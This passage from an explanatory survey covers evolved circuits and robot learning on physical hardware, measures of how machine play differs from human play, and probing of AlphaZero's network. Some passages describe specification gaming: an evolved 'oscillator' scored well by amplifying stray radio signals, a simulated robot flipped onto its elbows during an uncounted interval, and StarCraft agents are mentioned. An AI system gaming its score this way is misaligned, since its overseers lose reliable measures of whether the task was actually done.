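The table gives success rates after training on 1,000 demonstrations per task. These rates do not show how much of the improvement came from pushing, because Li and colleagues illustrated the behaviour with pictures and did not count how often it occurred. The robot may also have become better at grasping. Li and colleagues describe pushing as more efficient, but report no comparison of time or energy.

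Reinforcement learning still needed demonstrations. A model given no demonstrations of these tasks never succeeded, so every attempt earned a reward of 0 and it learned nothing. When the model was first trained on 100 demonstrations, reinforcement learning raised its success rate at moving the can from 9.4% to 51.6%. The robot had to succeed by the demonstrated method, or by accident, before reinforcement learning could favour a different method.

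People often slide cups and plates across tables, so pushing a can is not a non-human strategy in the ordinary sense. It was new only compared with the demonstrations, which a program had generated. The gripper probably contributed to the change, because its two stiff fingers have to line up with the can to grasp it but only have to touch the can to push it. A person wearing thick gloves might push it too.

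Pushcut also hasn't been shown to work on real robots. Li and colleagues ran policies on real robot arms, and average success rose from 17.5% to 38.5%, but on four other tasks: stacking bowls, placing a cup, picking up a bottle and pressing a bell. Pushing depends on how an object slides, which varies with the surface, so a can that slides neatly in simulation might tip over on a real tablecloth.

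Some later work gives robots less freedom. *RL Token* (2026), which trains on physical robots, keeps the policy's actions close to those of the original model and also learns from human corrections. This makes training safer and faster on expensive hardware, but it makes a discovery like pushcut less likely. The obvious next experiment is to compare how often real arms push in the can task with and without such a restraint.

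## What machines learn from physical trials

Some machines learn from trials on real hardware, with no simulator or only partial help from one. Simulator errors then stop mattering, but the agent can use any physical effect that changes its score, including heat, stray electrical signals and quirks in individual parts.

Physical trials are also scarce. Dactyl's simulated hand had about 100 years of practice. QT-Opt, an unusually large project, learned to grasp objects from over 580,000 grasps by real robot arms, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). Most projects manage far fewer because of wear, breakages and resets, which also make simulation attractive.

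### A circuit that depended on its chip

The strangest solutions found on hardware are electronic circuits designed by evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of designs and builds the next generation from altered copies of the better ones, whereas reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single policy. Evolved circuits therefore show what a search guided by a score can do with real materials, but are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

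Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used evolution to configure a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or timing components for this, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit had only 100 logic cells, each of which reacts in a few nanoseconds, and one cycle of a tone lasts about 100,000 times longer than a cell's reaction.

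Each candidate circuit heard five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. Its score was

(1/10)·| k₁·Σ(readings at 1 kHz) − k₂·Σ(readings at 10 kHz) |

where a reading is the output voltage added up over one burst. The constants k₁ and k₂ closed a loophole. Without them, a circuit that merely passed its input to its output earned a small score, because the two tones gave slightly different readings, and the search could not get past such circuits.

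The experiment took two to three weeks to run 5,000 generations of 50 candidates each, at five seconds per candidate. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, an instrument that plots voltage over time.

Thompson then held cells at a constant value to see which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant still severely damaged the circuit's performance. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

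Engineers avoid such effects because they have to understand what they design. They divide a circuit into parts, limit how the parts interact, and treat each signal as on or off. A person designing Thompson's circuit on paper would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once, whereas the search only had to measure the output. Thompson thought the result used much less of the chip than a human design would, but he had no human design to compare it with and conceded that a brilliant engineer might prove him wrong.

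The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree temperature range of the search and began to make errors outside it. When Thompson loaded it onto another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. To make circuits more robust, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips held at different temperatures. This is the physical counterpart of domain randomisation, and it would penalise circuits that work on only one chip.

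### The oscillator that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, with a target frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. Oscillators usually rely on a capacitor for timing, but large capacitors are hard to build into chips, so Layzell tried to do without them. The search could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches.

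Rewarding only oscillation had failed in preliminary experiments, because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate and the search had nothing to improve on. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was noise:

score = a + k·(f_min/f_max)·(f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the signal, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. The ratio f_min/f_max is higher when the frequency is steadier, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. A circuit with a frequency of 60 Hz or below scored only a. That rule kept the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity from counting as oscillation, so Layzell had anticipated one signal from outside the circuit.

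He had not anticipated the others. The formula has no term for a signal's source, and the equipment took only 20 samples, 100 microseconds apart, so any outside signal that stayed steady for two milliseconds could score well.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a very high resistance. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone's hand came near.

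The radio exploited the scoring method by using a signal that happened to be present in the laboratory. A longer sampling period would probably have exposed this, since the frequency was steady only briefly. As with the StarCraft agents that handed over their soldiers, the score looked good, and someone had to examine the behaviour directly to find the problem.

Dharna and colleagues treat the radio as a warning that anything in the surroundings can become part of a solution. The circuits that did oscillate are better evidence for this, because they performed the intended task and still depended on odd features of the room. Some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains. Reloading the circuit made it work again, with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only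 while the oscilloscope for checking them was attached, because it gave them a path to ground.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because whoever writes a simulation decides in advance which outside influences can reach the circuit, and nobody would have included the computers across the room. When they simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected to find, the simulated versions failed to oscillate.

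An unusual solution found on hardware is not always fragile. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici with small robots with two wheels and two light sensors. In the textbook design, each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side, which steers the robot towards a light. The evolved robots often reversed into the light instead, or approached it in spinning loops.

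Spinning worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook robot could not correct its course quickly enough. Spinning robots also got stuck in corners less often, and their performance depended less on differences between individual robots. The search may have arrived at spinning partly because many combinations of settings produce it, while the textbook design needs a delicate balance. A search would therefore come across spinning sooner even if the two designs worked equally well.

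### Recovering from a broken leg

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used simulation to collect possible solutions and physical trials to choose among them. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors. Before it walked, a search in simulation built a map of different gaits, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. With five possible values per foot, the map had 5⁶, or 15,625, cells, and the search filled about 13,000 of them, each with the fastest gait it could find. The same kind of search later produced the simulated humanoid that moved on its hips.

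Building one map took 40 million simulated trials and about two weeks of computing. The real robot needed roughly eight seconds per trial, so the same search on it would have taken about ten years.

When damage slows the robot down, it tries a promising gait from the map and measures its speed. It then revises its predictions for similar gaits too. Leaving out measurement noise, the revised prediction for a gait x after one trial is

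P(x) + s·(measured speed − predicted speed of the gait tried)

where P(x) is the speed of x in simulation and s, between 0 and 1, is its similarity to the gait just tried. Suppose the robot expects 0.30 metres per second from a gait and gets 0.10. A gait with a similarity of 0.5 and a predicted speed of 0.28 then drops to 0.18, while a very different gait keeps its prediction. One failure can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits. The choice of the next trial balances high predicted speed against uncertainty, and the robot stops when a gait reaches 90% of the best speed still predicted anywhere on the map.

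Cully and colleagues ran 240 such experiments on the physical robot, 40 for each condition. They compared the results with a standard gait designed by hand.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Median after adapting (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
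| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four cases of unrepaired damage, the robot recovered in a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. The comparison with the standard gait favors the method, because that gait could not adapt, and an engineer who knew which leg was missing could have written a better one. But the robot had no information about what was broken.

In the physical trials, the robot only chose among existing gaits. With the middle left leg missing, most of the gaits that still worked well barely used that leg, much as an injured animal limps.

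The strangest gait on the map came from the simulator. One cell required all six feet to stay off the ground, and the researchers assumed that it would remain empty. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The measurements ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the flip did not count. Lehman and colleagues describe this gait only in simulation, so it is evidence of what a wide search can find, but not strong evidence about learning on hardware.

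### Robot arms with a human at the controls

Reinforcement learning can also train a real arm directly. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built HIL-SERL, a system that learned tasks such as fitting a memory card into a computer. For each task, people first steered the arm through 20 to 30 demonstrations. An operator then watched the training and, on most tasks, took over when the arm got stuck or into trouble. The operator took over less often as the arm improved. A network trained on camera images judged whether the arm had succeeded, and the reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

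HIL-SERL drew half of each training batch from human demonstrations and corrections, and half from stored experience from training. The human data therefore had a lot of influence, but HIL-SERL did not penalize the policy for acting differently from people. It used human actions to learn which situations lead to success, and the policy could choose a different action wherever it had a higher estimated value.

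The researchers compared each policy with one trained by imitation, in most cases on a similar amount of demonstration and correction. These are some of the results:

| Task | Training (hours) | Success, imitation | Success, reinforcement learning | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
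| Mount top panel of a shelf | 1 | 35% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Across all the tasks, average success rose from 49.7% to 100%, and average time fell from 9.6 seconds to 5.4. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts, so a true rate of 97% would still produce a perfect record about 5% of the time.

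Luo and colleagues call the speed superhuman, but they report times for the imitation policies, not for the human operators. A policy that imitates people badly can be slower than they are. Even a comparison with the operators would only measure how fast people work when steering a robot by remote control, which is harder than using their own hands.

The gain in speed comes from the discount factor, γ. The only reward comes at the end, so success after T steps is worth γᵀ. If γ were 0.98, for example, success after 100 steps would be worth 0.13 and success after 50 steps 0.36. Imitation learning does not reward speed in this way, and it also copies the operator's hesitations.

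### New strategies or better execution

Luo and colleagues write that their method can discover "novel, superior strategies". In their best examples, the robot recovers from a problem. When a car dashboard panel jammed, the robot lifted both arms to break contact and tried again. When someone forced its gripper open, it picked the part up again. The researchers did not program these reactions and attribute them to the robot's own exploration. But a person with a jammed part would also pull back and try again, and the operators may have shown the robot how to do this when they took control of it.

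Their analysis of the memory card task suggests that the robot refined the movements it was shown. As training went on, the positions the arm visited formed a funnel leading to the slot, concentrated around the demonstrations and corrections. The robot seems to have learned to follow the human route from more starting points and with smaller errors. In the Jenga task, the policy's actions became almost identical from one attempt to the next, which looks like someone perfecting a stroke. The researchers did not measure how far the finished movements departed from the demonstrated ones, so they could have missed a new technique in one of the other tasks.

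In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied reinforcement learning to longer tasks. They trained a vision-language-action model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then had robots attempt tasks with it while people judged the outcomes and sometimes stepped in. A second network learned to predict how far each attempt was from success, and actions that reduced that predicted distance by enough were labelled good. The model trained on all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input, and could then favour actions labelled good.

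This method also stays close to its data. The policy it aims for is

π_new(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·[π_ref(a | good)/π_ref(a)]^β

where π_ref is the policy that produced the data and β controls the size of the change. At β = 1, the new policy simply acts as π_ref did when its actions were good. Suppose π_ref pushes an object 1% of the time and lifts it 99% of the time, and that 80% of the pushes are good but only 40% of the lifts. The new policy would push about 2% of the time. If those proportions stayed the same, pushing would need seven rounds to become the usual choice. An action that never occurs in the data would never appear at all.

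On some of the hardest tasks, the robots more than doubled the number of jobs they completed per hour and roughly halved their failures. One made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, halving the failures doubles the successes only when two-thirds of attempts had been failing. On a task with a lower failure rate, the robot must also have become faster. These figures measure speed and reliability, and a robot could improve both while folding a shirt by exactly the same method as its demonstrators.

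### Why physical robots may surprise people less

Demonstrations, corrections and safety limits act as human priors. Demonstrations determine where the search begins. An operator who steps in when the arm reaches what Luo and colleagues call an "undesirable state" may cut short an unusual movement that would have worked. Limits on force and position rule out other movements before training starts.

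Robots find it hard to learn without human demonstrations and corrections. HIL-SERL never succeeded on any of the three tasks where the researchers removed both. SimpleVLA-RL's simulated robot also failed without demonstrations. When HIL-SERL's real arm had 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time with the memory card, never with the dashboard, and every time at flipping an object. The flipping task would be a good place to look for new techniques, because the robot mastered it without an operator correcting it.

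Thompson's search for a chip configuration used none of these priors. It started from random circuits, nobody corrected it, and no configuration could damage the chip, so he did not need to forbid any. Watson and Ficici's spinning robots also learned without demonstrations. The contrast fits the idea that human guidance suppresses novelty, but does not prove it, because circuits and robot arms differ in too many other ways.

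The small number of trials could produce the same pattern. An arm that takes ten seconds per attempt makes at most 540 attempts in an hour and a half. If an unfamiliar movement occurs by chance once in 10,000 attempts, the arm has about a 5% chance of producing it at all. The same movement would occur about 58 times in QT-Opt's 580,000 grasps. Box surfing took about 380 million games to appear in hide-and-seek.

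Some tasks also leave little room for an original approach. A memory card, for example, fits its slot in only one way. And researchers who want a reliable assembly robot have little reason to report that it holds the card strangely.

Several newer methods rely on human guidance at least as much. *ReF-HIL* (2026) trained a real arm on five tasks, starting each with 20 demonstrations and continuing with human corrections. The actions people chose shape its estimates of which actions are valuable. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes HAPO, which uses human interventions to steer a robot away from "unsatisfactory motions". In such methods, the operator decides which motions are unsatisfactory and may not recognise a better technique on first seeing it.

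## How far machine behaviour departs from human behaviour

A commentator or robot operator may notice that a machine is acting strangely, but can't measure how strangely by impression alone. Researchers can measure this more exactly in board games, because websites have kept records of hundreds of millions of human games. They can train a network on these records to predict what people do in a given position, then test how well it predicts a machine's moves.

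### Surprise and value

If the network gives a move the probability p, the surprise of that move in bits is

−log₂ p

A move that people choose half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, Google's estimate for Move 37, has a surprise of about 13.3 bits.

Ordinary human moves score much lower. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the moves of online chess players. One of the smaller networks had an average loss of 1.387, which is 2.0 bits if they used natural logarithms, as is usual. Human moves were therefore, on average, about as hard for it to predict as a choice among four equally likely moves.

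The average surprise of all a machine's moves measures its style as a whole. Subtracting the machine's own randomness from that average gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which human-prior methods penalise.

A blunder can be as surprising as a brilliant move, since people rarely give away a queen for nothing. Surprise therefore has to be combined with a measure of the move's value, such as a strong program's estimate of how it changes the chance of winning.

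A move's surprise also depends on whose games the network learned from. *Matilda* (2026) describes a Go network, made for KataGo, that predicts human moves for a chosen playing strength and era. With such a network, the same move could have high surprise for players of 2010 and low surprise for players of 2020. Probability estimates for very rare moves are also rough, and a tenfold error changes the surprise by 3.3 bits.

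### A human-trained network and a self-taught one

While developing AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games from an internet Go server. They then compared how often each network's first choice matched a professional's move and how well each predicted the winner.

| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
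| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught for 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. They also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting the winners of professional games, but their figures show that AlphaGo Zero had the lower prediction error.

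The difference in match rates is smaller than AlphaGo Zero's reputation might suggest. A network that had never seen a human game still picked the professional's move about half the time. The human-trained network missed 45.7% of the moves, so many of the self-taught network's misses probably came in positions with several reasonable choices. The larger self-taught network was both stronger than the smaller one and closer to professional play. It had also trained for longer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of training time.

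The test probably understates how predictable professionals are. The network trained on human games learned from amateurs, and it matched 60.4% of moves in other games from the same server. A network trained on professional games might have matched more than 54.3% of professional moves. The test also used each network's first choice without search, so it does not show how often the full AlphaGo Zero program would have agreed with professionals.

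### Chess networks that imitate a chosen level of player

Differences in strength complicate any comparison between machines and people. A program that plays much better than amateurs will often choose different moves because they make mistakes. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) addressed this with nine chess networks called Maia, each trained on games from players within a 100-point rating band. The bands ran from 1100 to 1900 on Lichess, a chess website where the average rating is 1525. Maia uses the same kind of network as AlphaZero, but it learns from human games and chooses moves without search.

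The researchers tested Maia on about 500,000 positions for each band. They excluded each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. For comparison, they tested 15 versions of the chess program Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth, and versions of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

Maia predicted human moves better than Stockfish or Leela, and each Maia network was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on. Leela predicted human moves more accurately than the limited versions of Stockfish, which gives some support to commentators who thought AlphaZero's style was more human. But any one version of Leela was about equally accurate for players of all levels, so it was not imitating a particular level.

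Weakening a chess program does not reliably make it play more like a person. The strongest version of Stockfish predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including fairly weak ones, better than the weaker versions did. A likely reason is that the best move is often also the most popular, as when a player recaptures after losing a piece. A weakened program misses some of these moves and makes mistakes in different positions than people do.

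Later versions put all skill levels into a single network. Maia-2 has 11 rating categories, from below 1100 to at least 2000. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes how researchers can keep the position fixed, change only the category and see which move the network predicts. They can therefore measure how surprising the same move would be from a beginner and from an expert.

Monroe and colleagues compared several of these networks on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The original Maia, using the network closest to each player's rating, predicted 51.6% of the moves, and Maia-2 predicted 52.0%. Allie, a larger model that reads the whole sequence of moves and uses search, reached 55.9%. Their own Maia-3 reached 57.1%, and *Matilda* calls it the most accurate predictor of human chess moves so far.

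A machine cannot match human moves perfectly because people are inconsistent. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the same amateur may choose different moves when the same position comes up again. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy for weaker and intermediate players seems to level off at around 50%, while better networks still bring gains of up to five percentage points for very strong players. Giving a small version of the network the previous seven positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly by improving predictions for weaker players. The right comparison for a machine's match rate is how often one person would match another in the same positions, which is well below 100%.

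A match rate can also penalise human-like variety. Suppose people choose move A 60% of the time and move B 40%. A model that always plays A matches them 60% of the time, but one that plays A and B as often as people do matches them only 52% of the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move accuracy for missing this natural variability. Average surprise avoids the problem, because it is lower for a model that gives A and B their true probabilities (0.97 bits) than for one that gives A 99% and B 1% (2.67 bits).

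Monroe and colleagues also used their network design in Leela, where it added more than 100 rating points. The same design can learn to imitate people or to beat other programs, depending on the games used to train it.

### Seventy years of professional Go

Human play changes too, and some of the change comes from studying machines. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.86 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. For each one, KataGo chose the move it considered best and estimated the chance of winning after its own choice and after the professional's. The quality of the professional's decision was

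100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

with win rates in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the decision scores 97.

The researchers scored each game's novelty as 60 − n, where n is the number of the first move at which the game no longer matched any earlier game in the database. A game whose first nine moves match an earlier game, but whose first ten match none, scores 50.

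Decision quality changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Novelty had been falling because a growing database leaves fewer untried sequences. But after 2016 and 2017, players began to depart from known sequences earlier.

Shin and colleagues then compared the novel moves with all the others, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. Before strong Go programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on average than the others. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, which cut the difference to about 0.09. Playing a novel move was therefore much less of a disadvantage, but on average it was still no better than following an earlier game.

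Novel moves also account directly for only about 3% of the total improvement, since each game has at most one in its first 60 moves. They may have helped indirectly, because every later move in the game follows an unprecedented sequence, but the averages do not show that they did.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's, and decision quality still rose when the researchers excluded these matching moves. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games had diverged from every earlier sequence of moves by move 21. Replies made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's recommended sequence improved too. The rise in human novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if programs had played them just before 2016.

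These results make it unlikely that players were only replaying whole openings from memory, but they are weaker evidence against more limited memorisation. A player can use a memorised corner sequence on a board that is new as a whole, or remember a program's second choice, which would improve the score without matching KataGo's first choice. The score also depends on KataGo's own evaluations, and professionals who study with similar programs may learn to play moves that KataGo rates highly, including any it overrates.

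A comparison of play before and after 2016 also can't separate the effect of the programs from anything else that changed in that period. *Computers and chess masters* summarises two studies that address this. Choi and colleagues found that decision quality stayed fairly stable until a free program of this type came out in early 2017, then rose by two percentage points in under two years, with the largest gains among younger players. The timing suggests practice with the programs mattered more than the shock of AlphaGo's victory. In the other study, Go players in the Korean Army who had no access to such a program did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Army life differs in other ways, such as the time for practice, but this comparison is better evidence about the cause than the historical trend alone.

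Human Go players had been moving towards the machines' choices long before they could copy them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that when researchers replayed 300 years of human games, later players' moves more often matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep increase after 2017. Some of the difference between machine and human play in 2016 may therefore have come from the limits of Go theory at the time. Using a network trained only on older games to represent human play would also exaggerate how much machines differ from current professionals. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* uses more recent records, with 31,559 games between people from 2016 to 2024.

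### Rock-paper-scissors

Match rates and surprise can show that two players behave differently, but not what strategy each one uses. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) looked for short computer programs that predict a player's next move in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Their data covered 411 people, who each played 300 rounds against one of 15 simple computer opponents, and four language models, which each made 90,000 choices against the same opponents. The researchers did not train the models on the game by reinforcement learning for the experiment, so any skill came from the models' earlier training and from information in earlier rounds.

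Wang and colleagues found the programs with AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best. A program scored well if it predicted moves accurately on data it had not been fitted to and was simple enough for people to understand. For each kind of player, the researchers then studied the simplest program whose accuracy was close to the best.

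The programs for people and for the stronger models had a similar structure. Both kept a table of how well each move had worked after each combination of previous moves, and both tried to predict the opponent. They differed mainly in how much detail they recorded about the opponent. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played rock, paper and scissors overall. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash counted what the opponent played after each of its previous moves, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept an even larger table.

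Suppose an opponent usually plays rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeats. It plays each move about a third of the time, so counting how often it plays each one doesn't help predict the next. Counting which move follows which reveals the pattern quickly. The program that models people could still learn to exploit the pattern through its table of what had worked, and people eventually won about as often as the stronger models. The models' main advantage was that they reached that level sooner.

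Wang and colleagues also tested each program on the other players' data. Even after they refitted its adjustable numbers, the program for people predicted language models less well than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs were likewise worse at predicting people. This suggests that people and models differ in how they play as well as in how often they win. Still, the stronger models seem to do a more detailed version of something people already do. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, kept the same simple count as people, and its win rate fell as the game went on.

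The researchers describe the programs as hypotheses, because code can predict a player's choices without working the way the player does. The human program describes average players, and an expert might track opponents in more detail. Memory may also explain the difference, since a language model's input includes the earlier rounds, while the people had to remember them.

### How often players repeat themselves

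*Learn2Play Bench* measures something different: whether players repeat their own actions from one attempt to the next. The similarity between two sequences of actions, a and b, is

2M/(length of a + length of b)

where M is the number of actions in matching stretches. Two ten-action sequences with six matching actions score 0.6. The averages of 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents come from 150 and 918 pairs of consecutive attempts.

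The human figure comes from the three players with the highest peak scores in each game, out of 21 to 30 students. The average student's best score was 43.6, compared with 79.1 for the top three, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for the game. The agents all used one model, Claude Opus 5, with six ways of handling past experience. One of the six kept no memory between attempts, so it had no way to avoid repeating itself. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that the most successful students varied their actions more than these agents did.

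The evidence that people recovered better than agents after a poor attempt is weaker. People reached a new personal best after 13 of 39 drops in score, and agents after 52 of 238. Even if all these cases were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Several cases come from the same players, which weakens the evidence further. Choosing people for their highest scores also favours those who set new records.

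Repetition also doesn't measure distance from human behaviour, since an agent that found the usual human plan and followed it every time would score close to 1. Two attempts can also share most of their actions but follow different plans, or follow the same plan with different actions.

### Measuring movement

Movement is harder to compare because it has no short list of legal moves. A network can learn which joint angles are common in recordings of people. But joint angles are continuous, so the network gives a probability density, and the surprise calculated from it depends on the units. Changing from radians to degrees adds about 5.8 bits per joint, or 140 bits for a hand with 24 joints, without changing the movement. Researchers can still compare two movements under the same model, but the total has no fixed meaning, unlike the 13.3 bits of a rare move in Go.

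Engineers can measure the distance between a humanoid robot's joint angles and those in a recording of a person, as they do when training with motion priors. They have to decide which human joint corresponds to each robot joint and which moments in the two movements to compare. A small distance shows only that the robot's movement resembles that recording. People reach for a cup in many ways, so a robot's movement could be far from one person's and still resemble another's.

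Simpler measures describe one feature of a movement. Researchers can use the Froude number to compare walking animals and robots of different sizes, and the share of time each foot spends on the ground to distinguish a walk from a hop. For hands, they can count how often people and robots use each type of grasp. Dactyl's tendency to favour its little finger could be tested this way, but its developers described the tendency without giving frequencies for the robot and for people.

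The comparison is more direct when people and programs control the same kind of machine, as in Swift's races against human drone pilots. With robot arms, a network trained on movements that people made by remote control could estimate how unlikely a person would be to take a trained policy's actions. None of the robot experiments described earlier reports such an estimate, which would measure departure from how people steer that arm rather than from how they use their own hands.

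A six-legged robot walking on its elbows has no human counterpart, because people don't have six-legged bodies. Researchers can instead compare its gait with those of other six-legged robots or insects.

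## What is found inside trained networks

Two agents can make the same move for different reasons, and the difference may not be visible in records of their behaviour, but researchers can look for it inside the networks. When a network processes a position, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next, and the last layer turns the numbers it receives into a choice of action. The activations have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they stand for and whether they affect what the agent does.

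### Reading a network and changing it

A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact about the position from the activations. The simplest kind is linear:

estimate = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations at one layer, w holds a weight for each activation, and b is a constant. To build a probe for "the opponent's queen can be captured", a researcher runs thousands of positions through the network and records z for each. An ordinary chess program labels each position true or false, and the researcher adjusts w and b, but not the network, until the estimates fit the labels. The weights w also form a concept vector, and moving the activations in its direction raises the estimate.

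An accurate probe does not prove that the network uses the information. Every fact about a position is implicit in the board, so a powerful probe could compute the answer even if the network does not. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw board or on a network with random weights. Even a probe that does better than these baselines may be detecting something that usually accompanies the concept, such as a general signal that pieces are exposed. The network may also compute a fact that its later layers ignore.

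A stronger test is to change the network's activations and see whether the agent acts differently. Researchers can set some activations to zero, replace them with activations from a different position, or add a vector that represents a concept. If the action changes as predicted, the activations probably help to cause it. But an intervention can also produce a combination of activations that no real position would, and the action may then change only because the network is disrupted. Comparing the result with the effect of random changes of the same size helps to rule this out.

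### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in a network that had learned chess without human games. They took many of these from the chess program Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written formulas for king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has two bishops. They fitted a linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of training.

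For concepts with a numerical value, the score was

r² = 1 − Σ(true value − estimate)² / Σ(true value − average)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The researchers also fitted a simple formula that predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from a few human concepts, to see which concepts mattered at each stage.

| Training steps | Change in AlphaZero |
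|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material, the total value of each side's pieces, begins to predict its evaluations |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard opening moves replace nearly random ones |
| About 32,000 | Many concepts become easier to read; king safety, threats and mobility begin to predict its evaluations |
| 64,000 | A probe at layer 10 predicts Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 |
| 128,000 | The values it gives to pieces approach those in chess books |

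Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reviewed games between versions from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, while the one at 32,000 evaluated it well. Later versions mainly improved in king safety. His judgement is separate support for the order in the table because he based it on the games rather than the activations.

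Probes for captures and checks became more accurate over the first few layers. Each layer combines information only from nearby squares, so following a bishop's move across the board takes several layers. The probe for whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move kept becoming more accurate through the network. The network therefore contained information about the opponent's possible replies before any search began.

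The probes missed some concepts, especially those involving pawns, and a few concepts had scores near zero throughout. AlphaZero may still have represented these concepts, because the fitting procedure penalised probes for using many activations. This makes concepts spread across many squares harder to detect, and pawns usually outnumber other pieces on the board.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. These errors reflected a difference in how Stockfish and AlphaZero divide the work between evaluating a position and searching ahead. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through the exchange, so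 its network has to account for the capture.

These results are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. They show that much of human chess theory can be read from AlphaZero's network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

### Two histories of the opening

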